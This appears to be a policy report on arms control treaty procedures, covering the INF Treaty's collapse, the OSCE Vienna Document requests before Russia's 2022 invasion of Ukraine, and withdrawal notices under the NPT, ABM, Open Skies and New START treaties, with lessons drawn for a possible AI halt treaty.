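Article XV's six-month notice period should have kept the ban in place while the parties made a last effort to save the treaty. But suspension for material breach lifted the ban on the first day, although the treaty remained formally in force. On 20 February, Senator Chris Van Hollen introduced a bill to close this gap by denying funds for any banned activity before the withdrawal took effect. The 60 days before suspension were also shorter than the Vienna Convention's usual three months, though the United States has never ratified that convention. Drafters of a halt treaty should therefore specify whether a party may suspend its obligations during the notice period, because an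 exit clause alone does not guarantee a standstill.

France and Germany still hoped to use the six months for talks. Putin told his ministers on 2 February not to start any and to wait until the Americans were ready for an equal dialogue. American and Russian officials discussed the treaty again in Geneva in July, but the meeting ended a day early and Ryabkov reported "no rapprochement".

### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

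More evidence on the missile's range appeared after the treaty ended. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had used the 9M729 in the war, the first confirmation of its use in combat. A second official counted 23 launches since 21 August 2025 and two in 2022. A military source said a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, more than twice the treaty's limit.

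These figures come from a country at war with Russia, but some of the evidence is physical. Debris from the 5 October strike in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv, was marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, judged that the engine and other parts matched what he expected of the missile. Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so if the missile was launched from anywhere inside Russia, it exceeded the limit.

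Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* followed in early 2026 with ten images of fragments from four regions of western Ukraine. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that the images showed the 9M729. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, though one of its reporters saw a marked fragment in person. Russia's defence ministry did not comment.

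This makes the American determination more credible but does not quite prove it. Russia could have extended the missile's range in the six years after the treaty ended, and the reports give no distance for the two launches in 2022. Still, a flight of more than 1,200 kilometres is hard to reconcile with Ryabkov's figure of 480 unless Russia substantially redesigned the missile. If the 2019 version already had the longer range, Russia was offering in Geneva to demonstrate a false claim.

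### Could consultation have produced compliance?

Many former officials thought in 2018 that the treaty could still be saved, according to reactions from officials and governments that Shervin Taheran collected for the Arms Control Association. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, said, "We should fix it, not kill it." He and other former officials urged Trump to seek technical solutions to both sides' complaints. Russia had shifted its position slightly by admitting that the missile existed, and by January 2019 it was offering to display it.

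But Russia's admission that the missile existed came from publicity more than from consultation. Washington had privately given Russia the test coordinates and company names, yet Russia kept denying that the missile existed until Washington published its name. Washington might have forced the admission years earlier by publishing sooner. Russia still denied violating the treaty, however, and there is no sign that any of the five expert meetings revealed a fact that Russia had withheld.

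Russia also had a reason to want the missile. Since the mid-2000s it had complained that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were building, and had raised the possibility of leaving. Coats believed Russia preferred to stay in the treaty and cheat, so that the United States would remain bound. If he was right, Russia knew it was in breach, and there was no misunderstanding for the meetings to clear up. Soviet officials had also known of their breach at Krasnoyarsk, but they had wanted new arms agreements from Washington.

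The Trump administration tried to give Russia a comparable reason to comply. In December 2017 it began research on an American missile of the banned type, which the treaty permitted as long as nobody tested or produced it. It also announced economic measures against entities that had worked on the 9M729. It promised to end both if Russia complied. Trump announced the withdrawal just over ten months later, so the administration combined talks with pressure only briefly.

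It is also uncertain whether Russian compliance would have kept the United States in the treaty. Washington said in December that it would, but Trump had also cited China as a reason to withdraw, which no Russian concession could have addressed. On this evidence, more meetings like those held since 2014 would almost certainly have failed. The case for applying pressure for longer is stronger but remains untested.

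### What the 60 days did for allied support

Allied governments objected in October 2018 mainly to how the United States made the decision. France asked all parties to avoid "any hasty unilateral decisions". Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called the announcement regrettable and a month later was still trying to persuade Washington not to leave in haste. Italy and Spain expressed concern. Britain, by contrast, promised to stand with the United States.

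At the NATO meeting of 4 December, the allies stated for the first time that Russia had violated the treaty. In July, according to a French spokesperson, they had only called a violation very likely. Their December statement did not comment on Pompeo's deadline. On 1 February 2019, shortly before the deadline expired, NATO announced that the allies "fully support" suspension and withdrawal, and that Russia would bear sole responsibility if the treaty ended. Two weeks later, Merkel told a conference in Munich that the cancellation had been unavoidable.

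This is the clearest effect of any procedural step in the INF dispute. The allies asked for a delay, received it, and then backed a measure that several of them had opposed. But the effect was limited, and other causes contributed. Coats gave allied officials an intelligence briefing in the days before the NATO meeting, which may have persuaded some of them more than the delay did. Once the United States had announced that it would leave, its allies also had an interest in showing unity, whatever they thought of the decision. Senator Edward Markey complained in August that Trump had not truly consulted the allies and had often forced them to support bad policies after the fact.

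The earlier years of contact with Russia also gave Washington a record it could point to. American officials repeatedly cited the 30 engagements, and when the treaty ended, France mentioned Russia's failure to answer requests for explanation. But the decision still surprised the allies in October, and their position changed after Washington consulted them directly.

The allies' support also did not extend to accepting new American missiles. NATO ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Poland's foreign minister, who backed the withdrawal, said his government opposed hosting missiles and would leave any decision to the whole alliance. The Pentagon spoke in August of basing conventional missiles in Asia, but Australia and South Korea said that nobody had asked them.

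### Whether the talks gave Russia time to deploy

According to the United States, Russia finished flight-testing the missile in 2015, deployed it in December 2016 and had several battalions of it by late 2018. The United States had no ground-launched missile of that range during this period. The dates fit Coats's view that Russia wanted the treaty to bind the United States while Russia built up its own force.

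Nothing in Article XIII stopped a party from declaring a material breach or giving notice of withdrawal while the commission was meeting, so the duty to consult does not explain why the United States waited. Congress considered a harder line as early as the defence bill for 2015. In its version, the House of Representatives called the violation a material breach and asked the president to consider whether the treaty still served the country's interests. Congress dropped that language from the final law and stated that keeping the treaty in force was in the interest of the United States and its allies. So, at least until 2018, the United States stayed because it preferred a treaty that Russia was violating to no treaty.

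That choice may have been reasonable given what officials knew. James Mattis, as incoming defence secretary in early 2017, wrote that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", although it could damage other arms control agreements if it went uncorrected. An earlier exit would have freed the United States to build its own missiles, but allies' reactions in 2019 suggest that it would have struggled to find a country willing to host them. The earliest delay may have helped Russia most, since Russia began testing the missile in the late 2000s and Washington did not complain until 2013.

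Withdrawal did not stop the deployment either. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, though Western governments said it had already fielded some 9M729s. By Ukraine's count, Russia fired two of them while the moratorium was in force. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer felt bound by the moratorium, saying the conditions for restraint had vanished, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reported that the ministry cited American plans to station new missiles in Germany from 2026. The ministry also complained that Russia had asked NATO countries for a reciprocal moratorium, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025).

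Russia gave notice and reasons for ending a voluntary pledge, although no treaty obliged it to give either. The run of 9M729 strikes that Ukrainian officials reported began 17 days later. In September 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was planning to test a ballistic missile with a range of 800 kilometres (Heins, 2026, *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*). The INF Treaty would have banned that missile too if it was ground-launched.

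## OSCE requests for explanation of unusual military activity, 2014 to 2022

The INF Treaty set no deadline for answering a compliance concern, and Russia left American questions open for years. The Vienna Document 2011 gives a government 48 hours to answer. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted this set of transparency rules for armed forces to reduce military risks and misperceptions. It is unrelated to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. OSCE diplomats call the document politically binding, which means that a state that ignores it breaks a promise but not international law, so the others gain no right to take countermeasures. The hardest test of the 48-hour rule came in February 2022, when Ukraine used it to question Russia thirteen days before the full-scale invasion.

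### From a question to a meeting of all members

Chapter III of the document covers activities of a state's armed forces that are unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant, and that take place outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. Any OSCE state with a security concern may ask about them. It need not be a neighbour, and Estonia joined a request to Belarus in 2022 although the two have no common border. A guide to crisis procedures by the OSCE (2011) sets out what follows:

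1. The concerned state asks for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. Both messages go to every OSCE state.
2. The state that asked may then request a meeting with the state that replied. The OSCE's chair holds it within 48 hours, and each side may bring in other interested states. The chair reports on the meeting to all members.
3. Either side may then ask for a meeting of all members, again within 48 hours. Two OSCE bodies hold it jointly: the Permanent Council, for general political business, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, for military matters. They assess the situation and may recommend ways to calm it or to halt the activity.

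A state that requests each step as soon as it is allowed can therefore get a meeting of all OSCE states within about six days. (Proposals for AI agreements include comparable deadlines of 36 hours and five days.) But no one rules at any stage on whether the activity was unusual or the explanation was true. A state that refuses to answer faces no penalty and may keep moving its troops throughout the process. The OSCE also decides by consensus, so the state being questioned can block a recommendation.

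Chapter III separately encourages a state whose activity worries a neighbour to invite foreign visitors to see it. By 2011 no state had done so.

The American and Soviet commissioners in Geneva exchanged their explanations in private. Explanations given under Chapter III go to every member and can reach the press within hours. In 2022, Belarus complained that it had learned of its neighbours' reaction from media reports that also quoted Belarus's reply.

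### The 9,000-troop threshold

Chapter V of the document separately requires states to announce large exercises in advance, whether or not anyone is worried. The duty applies to any activity with at least 9,000 troops, including support troops. If commanders call an exercise without warning the troops taking part, the state need only announce it when it begins. This exception lets armies test their readiness, but it also lets a government assemble a large force before officially telling its neighbours.

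A state can also stay under the threshold by counting one deployment as several. In January 2022 Belarus and Russia began preparing a joint exercise in Belarus called Union Resolve. A Belarusian general said that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part, along with Russian airborne troops and units from Russia's far east. The United States put the Russian contingent at roughly 30,000. Belarus nevertheless maintained that the exercise was below the threshold, and it told Lithuania that some of the Russian units were performing border defence tasks outside the exercise.

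American diplomats called the claim "not credible at all", according to the record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022). They asked whether the exercise and the border tasks came under a single operational command, since Belarus itself had described them as one "complex event". Belarus gave no total that would have let anyone check the claim. It had also refused a Latvian inspection request, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, while tens of thousands of soldiers trained together. An AI halt treaty triggered by the size of a training run would similarly encourage parties to declare one large run as several small ones.

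Chapter III of the Vienna Document sets no numerical threshold, so a state may have to explain a deployment that it did not have to announce. Russia and Belarus conflated these two duties in 2022. Each argued that it was conducting no activity large enough to require notification, and that Chapter III therefore did not apply.

### Uses from 1991 to 2021

The OSCE's guide lists seven uses of the procedure between 1991 and 2008, and nearly every state questioned replied. In August 1991 Hungary asked Yugoslavia about flights over Hungarian territory and troop movements near the border. Yugoslavia answered, and the two states met and agreed on a joint report. In 1999 Belarus asked seven states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The OSCE counted replies from all but one, but Belarus later said that several of its requests had been ignored.

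The 2008 case ended worst, with Russia and Georgia at war by August. In late May, Georgia had asked Russia to explain an incident with a drone over Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Two days later, Russia asked Georgia to explain its drone flights and alleged ceasefire violations. Both governments answered every request and met, and Russia itself asked for the joint meetings of all members.

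States invoked the procedure several more times in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and again in 2021, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022). Belarus judged that the whole series had brought no benefit and had only raised tensions. Belarus was not neutral, since it was being questioned itself at the time, but Ukraine was also dissatisfied with the results. In April 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up near Ukraine, OSCE delegations recommended steps to reduce the tension, and Russia announced that its units were going home. By Ukraine's account, much of the equipment stayed near the border and reinforcements later joined it. No invasion followed that year, so the governments that met in February 2022 had recently seen a similar build-up end without one.

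### Russia's denial and Belarus's partial answer

Two requests ran side by side in February 2022, and each took a week from the first question to the meeting of all members.

| Step | Ukraine's request to Russia | Baltic states' request to Belarus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | 11 February | 9 February |
| Reply | A denial of any unusual activity, repeated on 14 February | A written reply by 12 February, without troop numbers |
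| Meeting with interested states | 15 February: 44 states attended, but not Russia | 14 February: Belarus attended |
| Meeting of all members | 18 February: Russia stayed away | 16 February: Belarus attended, Russia stayed away |

Ukraine asked Russia for the purpose, exact location and end date of its activities, and for the number and type of units and equipment, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. When the deadline passed, the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had failed to respond (Ukrinform, *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*).

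Russia's foreign ministry said it could have ignored the request because Ukraine had called Crimea temporarily occupied. Instead, it said, it had told the other states that Russia was doing nothing unusual near Ukraine, so there were no grounds for the procedure. It accused Ukraine of massing its own forces and shelling civilians in the Donbas region. In the same statement, translated in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*, the ministry said Russia would attend no meetings and opposed any decision made at them.

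Other governments confirm that Russia replied in some form. Canada complained that the response made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns, and Germany complained that Russia "did not reply properly" and gave no information at all. Russia thus denied the premise of the question. The denial had few consequences for Russia because Chapter III names nobody who can decide whether an activity is unusual, so in practice the state under suspicion judges for itself whether it has anything to explain.

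Belarus also disputed the premise, but it sent a delegate to both meetings, while saying that its presence did not mean it accepted the use of Chapter III. It pointed to two statements it had made about the exercise at the Forum for Security Co-operation, a notice of 8 February, and briefings for military attachés. It invited Lithuania and Latvia to observe the final days of the exercise and accredited more than 150 journalists. The Baltic states thanked it for engaging and repeated their questions about the number of troops, their equipment, and the date on which the Russians would leave.

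Belarus never gave that date. On 24 February, eight days after the second meeting, Russian forces crossed into Ukraine from Belarusian territory as well as from Russia. A government that judged the threat from each country by its conduct in Vienna would have worried less about Belarus, even though Kyiv is much closer to the Belarusian border than to the Russian one.

### What the refusal was worth as evidence

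A refusal to answer is evidence of a planned attack only to the extent that a state with harmless plans would have answered. Russia's refusal was some evidence by this standard. Russia had replied and attended in 2008, so it was not staying away simply out of habit, and a government that wanted calm could have named a date for its troops' return without giving up much.

Russia may have had other reasons to refuse. It objected to the wording on Crimea, and it might have kept its troop numbers secret in any case. It was also then demanding concessions from the United States, and a state that masses troops to extract concessions gains from keeping others uncertain, whether or not it means to attack. The inference is weaker still because, in these few cases, co-operation was no better a sign of peace than refusal. Russia took full part in 2008 and was at war within three months, and Belarus took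 part in 2022 and served as a base for the invasion.

Few people expected an answer. On the day of the request, Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) described it as unlikely that Ukraine would learn what Vladimir Putin intended. The refusal gave governments that had expected it little reason to change their views.

They also had better evidence. At the meeting of 18 February, Ukraine counted between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops close to its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022) gave a higher figure of between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Canada cited commercial satellite images that showed more units arriving while Russia was announcing withdrawals.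 An honest Russian reply about numbers would have told these governments little they did not already know.

The requesting states did not know Russia's intentions, and Russia could have lied about them. Questions about unit names and return dates were more useful because other states could have checked the answers. If Russia had promised that a particular division would be home by 20 February, satellites could have shown the next day whether it was. Russia avoided making any such claim by denying everything in general terms. Drafters who want an explanation duty to produce information would do better to prescribe questions with checkable answers than to ask for an explanation of the activity.

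The public statements contain few signs that Russia's refusal changed anyone's preparations. The record of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) includes a European Union warning of "massive consequences and severe cost" for further military aggression, but not for the failure to answer. Germany and France condemned Russia for boycotting the procedure "from the very beginning". In the same statement, they promised to keep their staff in the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine and said they would hold Russia to the withdrawal it had announced. Ukraine remained "convinced that diplomacy will prevail". Some governments may have prepared more urgently in private, but if they did, the troop numbers are the more likely reason.

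Ukraine asked the other states to use the discussion as a basis for concrete action in Brussels and their own capitals, because it wanted more from the meeting than a list of recommendations that Russia would ignore. The head of the Russian arms control delegation, who had not attended, told TASS that the meeting adopted no resolutions (*OSCE meeting on situation at Russian-Ukrainian border yields no resolutions*).

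The procedure did lead Russia to tell every OSCE state in writing, ten days before the invasion, that it was conducting no significant military activity that it had to disclose. More than forty governments attended a meeting to hear Russia's explanation, but Russia stayed away. This probably made it easier for Ukraine to show that it had tried every peaceful means, and Canada praised Ukraine's restraint. It is impossible to tell whether the procedure won Ukraine any support that the invasion would not have won it anyway.

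Lithuania complained that Russia had also used the procedure to build a pretext for war, by filling its official notifications on the OSCE's communications network with claims that Ukraine was about to retake the Donbas by force. A duty to give reasons burdens a state that plans to attack, but it also gives that state an official channel for justifying the attack.

### A state that was not planning to attack

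The procedure suits a government that has alarmed its neighbours by accident and wants to reassure them. Such a government loses little by naming its units and their return dates, and gains if the neighbours stand down. The closest example is the Hungarian case of 1991. Yugoslavia was fighting inside its own borders and had no evident plan to attack Hungary, and the two sides went from a question to a meeting to a joint report within days. But the guide does not record whether the flights stopped, so even this case is evidence only that the procedure can run smoothly.

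Routine announcements give some support to the same view, since governments with nothing to hide from Belarus evidently found it easy to be open. Lithuania notified others of two linked exercises on its territory in 2022, one of them multinational, and was due to host two Belarusian officers as observers in early March. The United States said that NATO members regularly announced even exercises below the threshold.

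A bluffing state is the harder case. It does not plan to attack but wants others to think it might, so it has the same reason as an attacker to refuse an explanation. A government that wants to dispel suspicion can do so by answering the 48-hour request, but the request does not help other states distinguish a bluff from a real threat. A rival in AI might also refuse to explain a training run to protect commercial secrets or to appear further ahead than it is, and either refusal would look like concealment of a forbidden model.

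### The document in 2026

OSCE states intended to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, but the 2011 edition was more than ten years old when Ukraine relied on it. Around 2016, some states proposed lower thresholds for announcing exercises, more inspections, independent fact-finding missions and a stronger Chapter III. In December 2020, 43 states declared that they wanted an update, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*. In March 2026, that article still described the 2011 edition as the existing text.

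Independent fact-finding would have addressed the main weakness of the OSCE process in February 2022, since inspectors could have counted troops whether or not Russia agreed that the deployment was unusual, though Russia would still have had to let them in. By October 2022 Austria's ambassador to the OSCE, Florian Raunig, had written in the foreword to Simonet's history, *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (2022), that well-proven instruments of security co-operation were in question or paralysed for lack of political will. In the same volume the OSCE's secretary general, Helga Schmid, called it premature to start rebuilding trust.

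Some analysts still treat the Vienna Document as a model. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes that states build on it to make their military uses of AI more transparent and predictable, within the OSCE region and beyond.

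## Giving notice and reasons for leaving an arms control treaty

A state that wants to end its obligations under an arms control treaty normally has to announce that it is leaving, whereas Russia could disregard Ukraine's questions in 2022 and still take part in the Vienna Document. Many arms control treaties have a supreme-interests clause for this purpose, as the INF Treaty did. The best-known example is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them.

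### What Article X asks of a departing state

Any party may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. The notice must state the events that "it regards" as having jeopardized those interests.

Evans (2021) points out in *Going, Going, Gone?* that the treaty defines none of these terms. During the negotiations, many states said that another party's failure to comply with the treaty, including a failure by the nuclear powers to disarm, might be reason enough to leave. The departing state decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and no treaty body reviews its decision. The state must still act in good faith, so it may not invent a threat as a pretext, but other states can rarely prove what a government believed.

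A state may also be able to leave before the notice period ends. Evans agrees with the lawyer M. Asada that the three months' notice is an obligation, not a condition of a valid withdrawal. On this view, a state that left immediately would owe the other parties some form of reparation, but its withdrawal would still be valid.

### Whether the Security Council may judge the reasons

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) argues that the UN Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons for withdrawing are good enough. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the treaty, rely on its drafting history. The withdrawal clause came from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which required a departing state to notify only the other parties and did not require it to give reasons. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify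 the Security Council and to state reasons.

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | The other parties | Not required |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | The other parties and the Security Council | Required |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | The other side | Required |
| Treaty on Open Skies (1992) | Six months | Canada or Hungary, and all other parties | Not required |

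Brazil objected in 1968 that the Council should not be involved in the procedure for leaving a treaty. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that a statement directly from the departing state would help the Council do its work. Egypt said that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power".

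Evans reads the clause the other way, because it does not authorize the Council to decide whether the conditions for withdrawal exist. The United States took the same view in 2007, telling the other parties that the treaty gave nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even if the reasons were "frivolous or improper". The drafting history also contains evidence for this reading. In 1963 Britain and the United States proposed a list of acceptable grounds and a conference of the parties, which a state wishing to leave could call to assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right based on national sovereignty, and the final text included neither the list nor the conference. The NPT's drafters therefore had a model for a review procedure but did not use it.

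The two positions differ less in practice than in law. Under the UN Charter, the Council can act against any threat to the peace, whatever a notice contains. It could order a state to delay a withdrawal it considers dangerous without ruling on the state's reasons. Article X gives the Council three months' warning and a statement of reasons to discuss. But the Council needs nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members to act, so a state that one of them protects has little to fear under either position.

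### North Korea's first notice, 1993

In the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to inspect other places near its declared site, and the agency's board supported them. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and the inspectors' alleged bias.

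Other governments used the three-month notice period to respond. By early April the United States, Britain and Russia had jointly questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider; China would not support anything stronger. North Korea also negotiated with the United States. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea suspended the withdrawal for as long as it "considers necessary".

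This is good evidence that a notice period can allow time for diplomacy. The deadline probably mattered more than the stated reasons, since North Korea got talks with Washington without having to defend them. But the talks only got North Korea to suspend its withdrawal. It now claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and denied that it had to let inspectors do their work. The Agreed Framework, which restrained its plutonium production, came only in October 1994. Bunn and Timerbaev credit the suspension to former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang, but Carter went in June 1994, a year after the suspension.

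North Korea offered no inspections during the three-month notice period either. Without inspections, a notice period gives the other parties time to talk, but it also gives the departing state time to hide things.

### One day's notice, 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down after October 2002, when the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in late December. On 10 January 2003 it lifted the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice and declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because all but one day of the notice period had run before the suspension.

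In its 2003 statement, North Korea gave new reasons for leaving, complaining that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. If the statement was a new notice, the three-month notice period had to start again, and North Korea could not leave until April. If it only completed the 1993 notice, Bunn and Timerbaev argue, North Korea had to rely on its old reasons, and a military exercise in 1993 could hardly justify leaving in 2003.

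Governments challenged this notice less than the first. The Security Council expressed concern in April 2003, and Evans cites a finding that no state has challenged the legality of North Korea's grounds. China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed a Council order. The Council went further only after North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, demanding in 2009 that it retract its announcement and return to the treaty. Evans takes this demand as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. In 2005, however, the leaders of the G8, a group of major powers that then included Russia, urged North Korea to "return to full compliance" with the treaty, as if it were still a party.

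Nobody had to choose between these views, because Article X does not assign the decision to anyone. Either choice would also have had a drawback. Accepting the withdrawal would have let a state break its obligations and then leave, while rejecting it would have committed other governments to enforcing the treaty against a state they were trying to bring into negotiations.

Some NPT parties proposed rules for future withdrawals. The European Union wanted a departing state's nuclear facilities to stay under inspection and be used only for peaceful purposes. A UN panel of former leaders wanted every notice of withdrawal to trigger an immediate check on compliance. The NPT parties agreed to neither proposal at their 2005 conference. Drafters of an AI halt treaty would have to decide whether similar limits should apply, after a party leaves, to any chips or research shared while the treaty was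 in force. They could also provide that a suspended notice lapses, so that a party that later decides to leave must start the full notice period again. That rule would matter even more with a longer notice period, such as the twelve months in one proposed AI agreement.

### The American notice under the ABM Treaty, 2001

The ABM Treaty prohibited missile defences that the Bush administration wanted to develop and test. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001), written by two Justice Department lawyers and dated 15 November 2001, advised that the president had the constitutional power to suspend the relevant articles on his own. Bush used the withdrawal clause instead. He announced the decision on 13 December, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002.

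In its notice, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed. It also said that some states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some of them were prepared to use these weapons against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It did not call any of these events extraordinary, and the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier. Bush mentioned the attacks of 11 September in his announcement, but the notice only alluded to them.

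Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, finds neither the American nor the North Korean arguments persuasive. He objects that the American notice lacked detail, and that a treaty about missile defences was not really about the spread of missiles. Evans rejects the second objection because the main purpose of a missile defence is to stop such missiles.

Russia showed its displeasure at the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. But according to Evans, no state, including Russia, challenged the American reasons for withdrawing. In 2002 the two governments also concluded the Moscow Treaty, which limited strategic warheads. Bunn and Timerbaev think this was probably one of the concessions Washington made for leaving the ABM Treaty. If so, Russia gained something from the negotiations around the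 withdrawal without disputing the American reasons.

Ahlström concluded that the duty to explain had not moderated either government's conduct and that neither had suffered for leaving. The first conclusion is consistent with the public record, but that record would not show cases where a government abandoned a withdrawal because it lacked a good reason. The second needs qualifying for North Korea. The Security Council later imposed sanctions on it, though after its nuclear tests rather than directly after its withdrawal.

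### The 120-day law and the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies let its parties, 34 of them in 2020, fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It required six months' notice of withdrawal. In 2019, when the Trump administration was considering leaving, Congress added another waiting period. The secretaries of state and defence had to inform four congressional committees at least 120 days before giving notice, and confirm that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other parties.

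The administration informed Congress on 22 May 2020 that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and did not wait out the notice period required by statute. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, records the legal advice the office had given beforehand. It argues that Congress could not make the president wait, because the Constitution gives him alone the power to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy, including the power to use a treaty's exit clause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee replied that the president had no right to violate the statute. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the withdrawal.

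*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) points out that skipping the four-month wait ensured that the withdrawal would be complete before the next presidential term began in January 2021. With the wait, the withdrawal could not have taken effect before March, and whoever was then president could have cancelled it.

The administration said it had met the law's other requirement by consulting widely. It described these talks as a way to help the other parties manage the risks of staying in the treaty and to prepare replacements for American imagery. Germany's foreign minister said he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Washington that Russia's conduct did not justify leaving. Twelve European governments regretted the decision, although they shared American concerns about Russian restrictions on flights.

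The treaty required the parties to meet after one of them gave notice of withdrawal, and they held an online conference on 6 July. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, but White House aides thought this unlikely. Congress could require a delay by law, but it had no quick way to enforce one. South Africa's High Court, by contrast, had stopped a withdrawal before it took effect.

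### Russia's suspension of New START, 2023

Russia avoided New START's exit procedure by suspending its participation instead of withdrawing. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. Johnson notes in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that it had a supreme-interests clause for withdrawal but did not provide for suspension. Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023 and stressed that Russia was not withdrawing.

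Before it suspended New START, Russia had blocked inspections since August 2022 and called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission that November. In January 2023 the United States found that both actions violated the treaty. Russia justified the suspension by accusing the United States of a material breach, and complained that American restrictions hampered Russian inspectors. It also argued that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Material breach and fundamental change of circumstances are both grounds for suspension under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but Russia did not wait the three months that the convention usually requires after notice.

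The State Department declared the suspension legally invalid, meaning Russia remained bound by the treaty. It also published a rebuttal of each Russian claim, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). This response was fuller than those to the American notice of 2001 and the North Korean notice of 2003, but it did not end the suspension. The United States stopped sharing its twice-yearly data in March and its daily notifications in June, calling these steps proportionate and reversible countermeasures.

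Suspension was milder than withdrawal in that Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and to continue announcing missile launches. But neither side could now use inspections to check those limits. A treaty could permit suspension but require the same notice and reasons as for withdrawal, which would also close the gap that the INF withdrawal exposed. However, a government that could not suspend quickly might decide to withdraw instead.

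### Landmines and Iran, 2025 to 2026

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the military threat from Russia. Outsiders could assess that reason fairly easily, because Russia was at war in Ukraine. Iran has threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

On 28 March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the lawmaker Malek Shariati said that members of parliament had submitted a fast-tracked bill to withdraw from the NPT. He quoted the treaty's Article X. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that parliament had not met since the strikes began. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that the bill's supporters cited the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and 2026, and the failure of international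 bodies to condemn them.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations. Lawmakers then submitted another bill, as Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on 20 September. The speaker had to approve the bill before parliament could debate it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Nine days later the deputy speaker said that parliament would consider leaving the treaty (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In mid-November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a national demand (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

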